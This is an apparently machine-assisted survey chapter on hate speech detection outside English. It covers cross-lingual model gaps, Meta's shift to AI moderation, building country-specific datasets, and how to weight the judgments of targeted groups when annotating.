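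Training raised the scores of Gemma, a model anyone can download, above o3's in Thai and Vietnamese, but lowered its score on Mandarin sentences from 77.0 to 65.0. Developers who train a model for one language should retest it in every other language they use it for.

The scores probably overstate how well the models detect hate speech. The sentences come from 655 English templates, which translators adapted with help from language models, so they mostly test whether a model recognises familiar kinds of hate in Thai. Slang was the hardest part of the suite, and Ng and colleagues left mixed language, such as Tagalog with English, for later work, although people in the region use it constantly.

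The results for Singlish, Singapore's local English, need the same caution. Gemma's score rose from 74.5 to 86.2 after training, although the Singlish part of its training data consisted of two general English datasets, one of them HateXplain. The test sentences also come from English templates, so they may resemble the training data more closely than real Singaporean posts do. The higher score therefore may not mean that ordinary English data works well for Singapore.

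Kara-Isitt and colleagues had five models label about 4,500 real posts from Urdu datasets as hate, offensive or normal. The models then translated each post into English and labelled the translation.

| Model | Label changed | Flagged in English but not in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
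| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

Only a minority of the changes were cases of harm that a model missed in Urdu. For GPT-4o, these cases account for 2.4 of the 18 percentage points. In the rest, GPT-4o either switched its label between hate and offensive or flagged only the original.

The language also doesn't explain every change. A fair comparison would measure how often a model changes its label when someone rephrases a post in the same language, just as Abercrombie and colleagues needed the items that had not switched. The study's English control posts can't provide this baseline because the study's design guarantees that they show no change. Random variation doesn't explain every change either, since statistical tests showed that every model's overall mix of labels shifted between the two versions.

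The last column also leaves out any insult that a model misses in both languages. Kara-Isitt and colleagues count 1,216 cases that the original annotators labelled "hate" and all five models labelled "normal". Nobody has yet checked which labels were right. In one early example the annotators seem to have been wrong, since the post defended a religious minority.

Two studies of Roman Urdu (Urdu written in the Latin alphabet) suggest ways to improve on a prompt without examples. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding labelled examples to the prompt raised the F1 score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 0.56 to 0.67. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that training improved all six models tested, with a best score of 0.94. Such scores can fall sharply on random posts, as they did in Nigeria, but the advantage of local labels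 is consistent with the findings of Nozza and of Chan and colleagues. Newer datasets in African languages are making local labels available to more developers.

All the models in these experiments are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may well have smaller gaps between languages.

### Meta's moderation outside English

Facebook's failure in Myanmar involved much more than one bad translation. The company commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess its role there. When it published the assessment in November 2018, Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

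In a 2022 report on Meta's handling of posts about the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had a model for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it may have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect.

Meta is now replacing much of its human review with language models. In March 2026 it announced systems that it said could adapt to cultural nuance, regional code words and slang, but the announcement included no accuracy figures by language (Meta, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the share would pass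 90% for some formats by the end of the year.

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's new moderation systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed legitimate posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their account, which also described "skeleton teams" with as little as half their former staff. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

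Both accounts could be true. Suppose Meta tested people and AI on the same 1,000 posts, of which 900 were in English and 100 in Burmese:

| Language | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 90 | 67 |
| Burmese | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 87 |

To use invented numbers, an AI could make 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in Burmese. The real results might instead be better in every language. The average alone doesn't show which has happened, especially if most of the test posts are in a few large languages.

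Meta's regular error figure can also hide a high error rate in one language. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced each quarter. If a language with 1% of all posts had ten times the error rate of the others, the worldwide rate would be only 9% higher than if every language had the lower rate. The denominator also includes the vast majority of posts, which nobody tried to remove, so the figure does not show what share of removals were mistakes.

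The employees' account gives no error rates either. Employees may see problems that the company's tests miss, but they probably also hear about the worst cases. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. That count depends partly on how many people know to contact the group, and it does not show how many takedowns were wrong.

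To settle the dispute, Meta would need to publish these figures for each language, and for each major dialect or country in the case of Arabic and Spanish:

- the share of removed posts that independent local reviewers consider wrongly removed
- the share of violating posts in a random sample that the system misses
- the same two shares for human reviewers judging the same posts

Measuring wrongful removals would take fairly little work. If 20% of removals in a language were mistakes, a random sample of 400 removals would usually give an estimate within four percentage points of the true rate. Measuring missed posts would require reviewing far more posts, because so few posts break the rules. Reversals on appeal are a poor substitute for either figure, since many people never appeal, and the employees told the Guardian that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

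## Building a dataset for a particular country

If existing models do badly on local posts, one option is to have people in the country label new posts. The dataset need not be large. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 YouTube comments from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. Local annotators decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if it did, whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. A small model trained on about 2,600 comments from the same country had a macro F1 of 0.70 on the negative, positive or neutral classification. When the researchers trained it on 6,400 comments from the other two countries instead, it scored 0.47.

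*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) divides the work into seven overlapping steps. For a single country, these can be reduced to five: list the groups that people attack there, collect posts, write a definition, recruit and train annotators, and check the labels. Builders should expect to go back a step or two after a trial run.

### List the groups

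A builder can start from an existing list of target groups, but the list may fit the country badly. In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) worked with 13 fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. The fact-checkers helped design the labels, then gathered 20,297 hostile posts and recorded whom each one attacked. The form they used listed groups such as women, immigrants and religious minorities, plus "any other". The table shows three categories as shares of all the groups recorded.

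| Target | Brazil | Germany | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other group | 30.5% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 30.3% |
| Large ethnic groups | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Historically oppressed castes | 1.3% | 0% | 15.7% | 0.7% |

The list covered nearly every target in Germany, where the researchers worked, but missed almost a third in Brazil. In Kenya, about three-quarters of the targets had no proper category on the original list because it lacked "large ethnic groups". The researchers added that category only after the two Kenyan annotators disagreed about the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin. One had classified them as ethnic minorities because political conflicts often set them against everyone else, while the other objected that both groups are large and hold power.

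Caste accounts for about one in six of the Indian targets. A dataset builder who used a typical American list of target categories (race, gender, religion, sexual orientation) in India would have had no label for them.

Dataset builders may also leave small groups off their lists because people rarely mention them. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau and colleagues kept only the communities that Nigerians mention most often on Twitter, which excluded the Tiv and Ijaw ethnic groups. Yet the word "Tiv" appears in about 4 of every 100,000 tweets, or roughly 4,000 of the 100 million from which they drew their training data, and they needed only 50 random tweets per community. If a small group faces serious attacks, a builder can usually find enough posts that mention it.

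### Collect the posts

A random sample shows what people in the country post, but it contains few examples of hate. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 20,000 random posts yield about 100 hateful ones. Most builders therefore search for keywords, a method used for 73 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed. Tonneau and colleagues used 89 insults and 45 words for communities to select 1,607 Nigerian tweets, about a third of which were hateful. At that rate, a builder has to label only about 300 posts to find 100 hateful ones.

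The keywords missed nearly everything else. Of the 49 hateful tweets in the random Nigerian sample, about 46 contained none of them. The list was not careless work, since it drew on published lexicons, online dictionaries and the knowledge of Nigerian colleagues. But a model trained only on the keyword sample would learn from a kind of post that makes up about 6% of hateful Nigerian tweets. (With only 49 tweets, the true share could be two or three times as high.)

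Collecting posts by keyword can also fill a sample with swearing. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three English datasets and reports that the more a dataset relies on keywords, the less abuse it contains relative to posts that are merely offensive.

Some words are insults in only part of a country. "Aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages for *AfriHate*, and because of such words, their first searches returned mostly harmless Hausa tweets. To improve their lists of search terms, they asked native speakers and social media influencers for more words. The influencers' followers sent in insults through an anonymous form.

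Koch and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4, suggest words and then asked three people with local knowledge in each country to correct the lists. Only 776 of the 1,530 final entries appeared in the comments the researchers had collected. Entries that nobody uses do little harm in a search, but missing insults are a bigger problem, and a language model may fail to suggest them.

A builder can reduce the bias of keywords in several ways:

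- **Let a model widen the search.** Tonneau and colleagues trained a model on the keyword sample, had people label 100 tweets that it scored highly, added these to the training data and repeated the process 25 times. This is called active learning. About a quarter of the new tweets were hateful, and 72.5% of those contained no keyword. With equal numbers of tweets and equal shares of hate, models trained on the new tweets did better on random ones. Muhammad and colleagues consider active learning unsuitable for languages with little data, but here it only chose the tweets, and Nigerians supplied the labels.
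- **Search for discussions.** Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, looked for Argentine news stories about Covid-19 that had attracted at least two replies containing slurs. They then labelled up to 50 random replies to each story, whether or not these contained a slur. About 15% of the 56,869 replies were hateful.
- **Ask people who see hate in their daily work.** Maronikolakis and colleagues' fact-checkers could take posts from WhatsApp groups, which a researcher can't search from outside. At €1.50 per post, the collection cost about €30,000. It contains no neutral posts, however, so a builder would have to add some before training a filter.

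The Argentine researchers also kept the news story with each reply, a practice worth copying. One reply to a story about neighbours who beat a suspected car thief to death reads "this is great, an example to others". Without the story, the reply looks friendly. Giving their model the newspaper's tweet as well as the reply raised its F1 score for hateful replies from 65.5 to 69.7 out of 100.

The builder needs a separate random sample for testing, whatever method supplies the training data. For each country, Koch and colleagues labelled 1,500 comments found with keywords, 1,500 random comments and 200 that contained no keyword. On all the comments together, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.64 at judging how a comment referred to gender, and their own small model scored 0.67. On the random comments alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 and the small model 0.64. A builder who tested only on the mixed sample could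 have concluded that the two models were about equally good.

### Write the definition

Wang and colleagues found that 53% of datasets used an existing definition of hate speech and 17% reported none. The obvious sources for a definition are the country's law and a platform's rules, but a post can violate one and not the other.

Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Act of 2008 bans stirring up "ethnic hatred", which it defines by colour, race, nationality and ethnic or national origin, so an attack on women or gay people falls outside the definition. India's criminal code bans promoting enmity between groups on grounds that include religion, caste, language and place of birth. Tonneau and colleagues' Nigerian guidelines, based partly on Facebook's rules, list ten protected attributes, including caste, sexual orientation and serious disease, but not language. A post telling Hindi speakers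 to get out of a city might therefore break Indian law without attacking anyone for an attribute on that list.

The choice of definition can change most of the hateful labels. Pérez and colleagues point out that hate speech in international law involves promoting violence, a condition that researchers who build datasets usually leave out. Pérez and colleagues left it out too, but had annotators record calls to action separately. At most 1,734 of the 8,715 hateful Argentine replies contain one, so the stricter definition would have removed at least 80% of them. Their definition also covers attacks on people for their appearance, criminal record or politics, which account for 45% of the targets they recorded.

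Some states define speech offences in a way that criminalises a minority. Ahmadis are a religious minority in Pakistan who consider themselves Muslims. Under Section 298-C of the Pakistan Penal Code, they can be imprisoned for up to three years for calling their faith Islam, or for outraging Muslims' religious feelings "in any manner whatsoever". If a dataset builder used this section to define hate speech, annotators would have to mark an Ahmadi's post "I am a Muslim" as a violation. The annotators would probably agree almost perfectly, and a model trained on their labels would flag the persecuted group's own posts.

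A dataset builder can label whether a post attacks people because of their identity, and treat its legality as a separate question. A company that must obey a local law can then apply it without changing what the dataset counts as hate. In a country like Pakistan, though, it would be safer not to label legality at all, because the labels would amount to a list of posts for the police to investigate.

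Political targets need similar care. Muhammad and colleagues count politics as a ground for hate, and it accounts for more than three-quarters of the targets in their Tigrinya data. A government could use a model trained on these labels to remove attacks on its party along with attacks on ethnic groups, though Muhammad and colleagues say nobody should use their data for automatic removal. Maronikolakis and colleagues put all attacks on politicians, the media and the state in their mildest category, which is for posts that should generally stay online.

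### Recruit and train the annotators

Precise rules for identifying hate make labels more consistent, but annotators also need local knowledge to apply them. Bhandari argues that with such rules, annotators need not share the background of the people under attack. But one Kenyan post says that "such horrible things can only be found in Luo Nyanza". To apply a rule about ethnic hatred to this post, an annotator has to know that the Luo are an ethnic group and Nyanza is the region where many of them live.

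The usual crowdsourcing sites have few annotators for African languages, so Muhammad and colleagues trained native speakers to annotate and appointed one person per language to oversee quality. Pérez and colleagues paid applicants to take a test on ten news stories. The six people they hired then labelled 15 more stories and received feedback before starting the main annotation.

| Researchers | Annotators | What they decided | Agreement |
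|---|---|---|---|
| Muhammad and colleagues | 3 to 11 per language | Hateful, abusive or neutral | Free-marginal kappa 0.46 to 0.81 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 4 Nigerians | Hateful, offensive or neutral | Alpha 0.70 |
| Koch and colleagues | 3 per country | Whether and how a comment refers to gender | Alpha 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya, 0.47 in Nigeria |
| Pérez and colleagues | 6 Argentines | Hateful or not | Alpha 0.58 |
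| Maronikolakis and colleagues | 13 in four countries | How extreme a hostile post is | Alpha 0.24 overall, 0.04 in India |

All these panels are small, and none can represent a country. The six Argentine annotators had all studied at university, mostly in the social sciences, and spoke the Spanish of the Buenos Aires region. Of the eight kinds of hate they recorded, they agreed least about attacks based on social class (alpha of 0.40). Annotators from poorer neighbourhoods might have labelled those replies differently, but there is no way to tell from the data. Koch and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and their three Indian annotators were all students in their twenties.

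A small panel that labels everything can leave a group out of the whole dataset. In India's 2011 census, about a sixth of the population belonged to the Scheduled Castes, the official term for groups that others once treated as untouchable. A panel of three Indians chosen at random would have no member from these castes 58% of the time (5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6). With a large crowdsourced pool, someone from these castes would label at least some of the posts.

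A questionnaire imported from another country can hide which groups annotators belong to. If a builder gave Indian annotators an American form asking their race, they might all tick "Asian", and the panel would look uniform whatever their castes. Adding a question about caste would fix this, but a builder with only three annotators should not publish the answers.

### Check the labels

A builder can't rank the datasets in the table by their agreement figures, partly because the measures differ. Free-marginal kappa assumes that someone labelling at random would use every label equally often:

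free-marginal kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of labels. In the earlier example of ten posts where hate was rare, the two annotators had an alpha of −0.06. Their free-marginal kappa would be (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.60, so the same answers would appear to show much stronger agreement.

Agreement also depends on how the builder chose the posts. In eight of their 15 languages, Muhammad and colleagues first had annotators pick out tweets that looked hateful or abusive. The average kappa is 0.73 in these languages and 0.58 in the other seven. The researchers attribute some of the high figures to this step, presumably because it favours clear cases. But seven of the eight also had only three annotators, while the others had four to eleven, and three people may agree on a common standard more easily.

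The task explains much of the low agreement between Maronikolakis and colleagues' fact-checkers. There were no neutral posts, so they had to separate degrees of hostility, which is harder than separating hate from ordinary talk. The most serious category, "dangerous", also required a speaker with great influence over the audience, but the second annotator saw only the text. The two agreed on only 19% of dangerous posts. They agreed much better about whom a post attacked (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69), so the labels for targets are more reliable than those for severity.

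High agreement between annotators can hide a shared mistake. About 11% of Koch and colleagues' Indian comments contain Tamil, but their Indian annotators reported knowing English, Hindi and Bengali, with partial knowledge of some other languages. The guidelines allowed translation tools. If all three annotators read the same faulty translation, they could easily agree on the wrong label, and India's alpha of 0.77 would not reveal the error. A Tamil speaker could check for this by relabelling a hundred of the comments that contain Tamil.

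A builder who reads through the comments that annotators disagreed on may find that the panel lacks a language or, as in Kenya, that the list of groups is incomplete. In Nigeria, the annotators reached no majority on how 306 comments referred to gender, compared with 42 in Kenya and 14 in India. One of the disputed expressions was "nwanyi oma", Igbo for "good woman", which could be a plain description or praise. None of the three Nigerian annotators reported speaking Igbo.

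To save money, Pérez and colleagues showed a reply to a third annotator only if at least one of the first two had called it hateful. This doesn't change the majority label, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. But when neither of the first two called a reply hateful, the dataset doesn't record whether the third would have. That matters if the third annotator is the only one who belongs to the group under attack.

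A builder can test how much the labels depend on the choice of annotators by asking a second panel, from another city and line of work, to label a few hundred of the same posts. If annotators from different panels agree clearly less often than annotators from the same panel, the builder should recruit more widely before labelling the rest.

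## Finding out what the targeted group itself considers offensive

A small local panel can leave out the group under attack, as the example of India's castes showed, and the other annotators will usually outvote any members who do take part. If a group makes up 5% of an annotator pool and five people drawn at random label each post, a panel has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one member. Members would form a majority, and so could decide the label by themselves, on about 0.1% of posts, or about 12 in a dataset of 10,000.

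| Group's share of the pool | Panels of five with at least one member | Panels of five with a majority of members |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% |

This matters only if members of the targeted group judge posts differently from non-members. Suppose members make up 5% of the annotator pool, and 90% of them consider a post hateful, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then 33% of the whole pool considers it hateful, and a random panel of five would label it hateful by majority vote only 20% of the time. With a panel of 25, that falls to 4%, because a larger panel more reliably reflects the pool's majority view. Where prejudice is widespread, the "correct" label can therefore be the view of the people who persecute the group, and a model trained on it will learn not to flag their posts.

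### How prejudice changes labels

The effect is measurable even in the United States. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Mechanical Turk workers rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs, including a standard set that measures racist attitudes. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Workers with higher scores for racist beliefs rated these five as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). The link appeared again in a second study with 173 people and 571 posts.

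The workers' own race mattered much less. Black workers rated the five posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white workers 3.59, a correlation of only about 0.1. A dataset builder who cannot recruit members of the targeted group might therefore improve the labels by screening out prejudiced annotators. Outside the United States, this would require new screening questions, because the American ones concern American racial politics.

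### Should the target group's judgement count for more?

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for giving the target group's judgement more weight than other people's: its members suffer the harm, and they probably know more about it. Their knowledge makes their ratings better evidence of what a post means, which is useful even when written rules decide what counts as hate. The harm they suffer is a reason to give them a say in the rules themselves, though this is a claim about fairness that labelling experiments cannot confirm.

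Members of a group rarely all agree on what is offensive. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which some members of a group use among themselves as a sign of solidarity or pride. They recruited 21 people through professional networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each person labelled 100 tweets containing a slur against their own group: the n-word, an anti-gay slur or the b-word. They judged whether a filter should report each tweet as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if the author was an outsider. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For authors within the group, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs. For outsiders, it was about 0.25 for two of the slurs and −0.06 for the n-word.

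Some of this disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one connected it with the singer Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Reclaimed slurs are also unusually hard to label, and no outsiders labelled the same tweets, so the study cannot show that members agree less than other people would. When members disagree, it is better to ask several of them and keep their separate answers than to return to a vote of the whole pool, since outsiders disagree among themselves too.

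The same study suggests asking group members about posts by authors from both inside and outside the group. For tweets with the n-word, the average gap between Perspective API's score and the share of annotators who would report the tweet was 0.14 when the annotators imagined an author from outside the group, and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. A filter that treats every author as an outsider will remove many posts that members do not want removed.

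Members may also act in their own interests, for example by trying to get criticism of their leaders taken down. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes an experiment with about 320 people who supported or opposed abortion rights. They flagged 65.4% of abusive comments about their own side and 53.7% of equivalent abuse of the other side. But they flagged only 5% of comments that merely criticised their own side, so most of them could tell criticism from abuse. The bias might be larger or smaller for the groups a hate speech dataset covers, because few people choose their ethnicity the way they choose a side on abortion.

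Dataset builders can reduce this problem by asking separately whether a post attacks people and whether it criticises a belief or a leader. Giving every group's judgement the same weight when that group is the target also helps. Neither step settles how to label a post that claims one group is hurting another, where both groups have a stake. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may handle such posts less easily.

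The objection with the most data behind it is that demographic details predict individual ratings poorly. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict how particular people had rated texts in five American datasets, for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. When the training data included other ratings by the same people, adding their age, gender, race and education improved predictions somewhat, but mainly for people whose combination of these details was unique. The model was apparently using the combination to identify them. For people not in the training data, predictions using these details were almost no better than predictions from the text alone.

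This finding counts against guessing what members think, but much less against asking them. It also concerns general traits. Knowing that someone is a woman may help little in predicting how she rates the politeness of an email, but more in predicting how she rates a post attacking women. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier studies seem to find the strongest effects when people rate posts attacking their own group, for example when LGBTQ people rate homophobic posts.

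Asking group members is hard on them, because they must read slurs and threats against themselves. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) still recommend it in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, provided that participation is voluntary and fairly paid, with clear warnings and mental-health support.

### Predicting the target group's ratings

Muhumuza and colleagues base their recommendation on an attempt to fix the problem after the posts had been labelled. They trained one model on HateXplain's majority labels and a second on the split between each post's three annotators (e.g. two-thirds hate and one-third offensive). A third model learned separately how each of 106 annotators labelled posts. All three models matched the majority label on at least 80% of the posts that annotators agreed about, but on only 55–58% of the disputed ones. About 30% of each model's predictions on disputed posts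 matched an outvoted annotator.

The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that had learned the outvoted annotators' view perfectly would also score badly against the majority label. A more basic problem is that HateXplain does not record who the annotators were, so nobody can find out whether an outvoted annotator belonged to the target group.

Fleisig and colleagues had this information in the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected from American residents. Each annotator had reported race, gender, LGBT status, education, politics and the importance of religion, among other things, and had answered a short survey about online life. The system that Fleisig and colleagues built works in three steps:

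1. A rating model receives the comment, a sentence describing one annotator and another sentence giving that annotator's survey answers. It predicts the annotator's rating, from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive).
2. A separate model receives only the comment and writes the names of the groups it might harm. It learned to do this from Social Bias Frames.
3. The program looks for those names in the annotators' descriptions, which gives it the members of the target group, and uses the rating model to predict how each of them rated the comment.

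The measure of success is the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. A prediction of 3 for someone who answered 2 has an error of 1.

| Information given to the rating model | Average error for individual ratings |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

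The error in predicting the target group's average rating of a comment fell from 0.76 to 0.59. That is accurate enough to flag comments for human review where members probably disagree with the majority, but not to decide borderline cases. Kumar and colleagues had only five people rate each comment, so the "average" for a small group may be a single person's rating.

The weakest step is identifying which group a comment targets. If the second model gets this wrong, the system predicts the ratings of the wrong group. In a hand check of 100 comments, the model's answer was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. The groups it missed were most often racial (33%) or religious (23%), and race and religion are common grounds for persecution.

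The rating model may also be recognising individuals, as Orlikowski and colleagues' model did. Kumar and colleagues' annotators rated about 20 comments each, and nearly every set of answers belonged to just one person. Fleisig and colleagues split the data by comment rather than by annotator, so most annotators in the test set were probably also in the training data. Adding an explicit ID number made the predictions worse, which is evidence against this explanation, but Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their model is bad at using numbers that have no meaning as text.

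### Letting the user choose a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used the same ratings with a differently designed model, which improved a great deal when given annotators' ID numbers. Its error was 0.90 with the comment alone, 0.81 with information about the annotator's groups added, and 0.61 with the annotator's ID number added as well. About two-thirds of the improvement came from learning how particular people rate.

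The user of their system specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example half women, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian jurors. The program draws annotators who match, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this 100 times and takes the median, so that one unusual jury does not decide the result. The jury's makeup can also depend on the comment, for example with more women for a comment about women.

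When 16 moderators of online communities designed juries, they chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as juries drawn from the original pool would have had. Their juries changed an average of 13.6% of decisions, and did so more often when annotators had disagreed about a comment. This does not establish that the new decisions suited the target groups better.

Someone still has to choose the jury, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a user could deliberately leave out a relevant group. A platform might do this under pressure from a government that persecutes the group. Fleisig and colleagues' system chooses the group automatically, which removes this opportunity, but it sometimes misidentifies the target.

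### Asking only three questions

Because questions about sexual orientation or gender identity can be intrusive, Fleisig and colleagues looked for a shorter questionnaire. Their version asked annotators only about their race, whether they consider toxic posts a problem, and which kinds of social media they use. These three questions gave an error of 0.79, the same as the full set of demographic questions but worse than the 0.69 from the demographic and survey questions combined.

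This would hardly help a group persecuted for its ethnicity. Race is one of the three questions, and the group's members may be afraid to answer that one or its local equivalent. The American categories would also hide the difference between Fulani and Hausa Nigerians, just as they would hide caste in India.

The full system needs to know annotators' LGBT status in its third step, although leaving out the question might seem to suit gay annotators better. Without the answers, the rating model can still predict how a given annotator would rate a homophobic comment, but the program cannot identify which annotators are gay, so it cannot report what gay people think. Fleisig and colleagues recognise this trade-off and suggest that other survey questions could serve as partial clues to group membership. However, if those clues were good enough for the researcher to identify gay annotators, anyone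 else who obtained the data could identify them too.

The way they chose the questions also favours large groups. LGBT status by itself gave an error of 1.0, averaged over all comments. A question that matters only for the few comments about gay people hardly changes that average, however much it matters for those comments, so the 1.0 doesn't show that the question is useless. The 0.79 is likewise an average over all annotators and comments. The improvement from 0.76 to 0.59 for target groups came from the version with every question, so it doesn't show how well three questions would work for them.

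### Members and non-members rate the same posts

To compare ratings by members of a targeted group with those by non-members, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States through Prolific for *ModelCitizens*. The dataset has 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The statements in these posts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written remarks about minorities, and a language model wrote replies to many of them. Three members of the targeted group and three non-members rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group.

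Members and non-members labelled 27.5% of the posts differently. Chance explains part of this, since two random panels of three would disagree 34% of the time about a post that 70% of people considered toxic.

For several groups, though, the disagreements leaned in one direction, which chance would not produce. Non-members more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. But for posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members saw. The first pattern may have arisen partly because non-members had to guess how a post would affect somebody else, and a cautious person might overestimate the harm.

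Americans outside a targeted group often overestimate how offensive its members find something. But in a country where the majority despises the group, outsiders would probably miss harm far more often than they exaggerated it.

Suvarna and colleagues then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on different sets of labels. They tested how often each copy matched the members' labels on 669 other posts.

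| Labels used for training | Match with members' labels |
|---|---|
| None (the model as released) | 64.3% |
| Non-members' labels | 72.3% |
| Combined vote of members and non-members | 74.9% |
| Members' labels | 75.2% |

Members' labels performed best, but they beat the combined vote by only two posts out of 669. They beat non-members' labels by about 19 posts, and some of that difference could be due to chance. Non-members' labels alone provided nearly three-quarters of the total improvement.

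The result for the combined vote depends on how the researchers built the panels. Members of the targeted group cast half the votes in *ModelCitizens*, but they would cast only about one in 20 if panels were drawn at random from a pool that is 5% members. Dataset builders who can fill half of each panel with members may lose little by merging the labels afterwards, but the experiment does not support merging votes from a pool with few members.

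Existing filters did worse than any of the trained models. Perspective API matched the members' labels on 58.6% of posts, and OpenAI's moderation service did so on 63.6%. About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a filter that flagged nothing would be right about 60% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the general models, reached 69.7%. Newer models may come closer, and *ModelCitizens* can be used to test them.

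### Asking a language model to answer as a member

If members of the targeted group are hard to recruit, a language model could annotate posts in their place. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) describes a platform that does this. For a post about Muslims, it prompts a language model to judge, as a Muslim annotator, whether the post is hate speech, then repeats the prompt with a Catholic identity. It can also search Wikipedia for background on each group and add it to the prompt.

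*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared the answers four language models gave when asked to respond as members of particular groups with those of 3,200 people in the United States. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. On questions about life in America and about politics, the models' answers often resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers. This was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

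They trace this to the training text, in which writers seldom state their identity. When a text does name a group, the writer may well be an outsider. The models' answers were also too uniform. In 100 attempts at a question, GPT-4 typically used only three of the five possible positions, fewer than real group members did.

There is less evidence about labelling itself, and it is less alarming. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson did not find the imitation effect when they asked models about the toxicity of three messages, because changing the identity made little difference to the answers. This result does not recommend the method, because if a model gives nearly the same label as a "Black person" and as a "White person", the instruction has added little information about either group.

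A model with no assigned identity can also match some groups' judgments better than others'. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 human labels from five datasets. In all five, both models' ratings correlated more strongly with White annotators' average ratings than with Black annotators'. No other difference between ethnic groups or genders was consistent.

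The datasets had fewer Black annotators, so their average ratings were noisier, which lowers a correlation. But a smaller gap remained when Alipour and colleagues compared individual labels and accounted for how difficult each post was. They estimated that a model that matched a White annotator 60% of the time would match a comparable Black annotator about 57% of the time. Gender and ethnicity together explained very little of the variation in how well the models matched people (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means they explain none of it). Adding other factors, such as the difficulty of the post, raised this to 0.213.

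### Groups missing from the pool

All these methods depend on labels that group members have already provided. The rating model of Fleisig and colleagues learned how Black or Muslim Americans respond from those groups' own ratings. Jury learning can only choose jurors from the dataset's annotators, and Gordon and colleagues designed the interface to refuse groups with too few of them. Suvarna and colleagues kept only the eight of ToxiGen's 13 groups that were likely to face online hate in North America and were well represented on Prolific. A group whose members hide their identity would not meet the Prolific condition.

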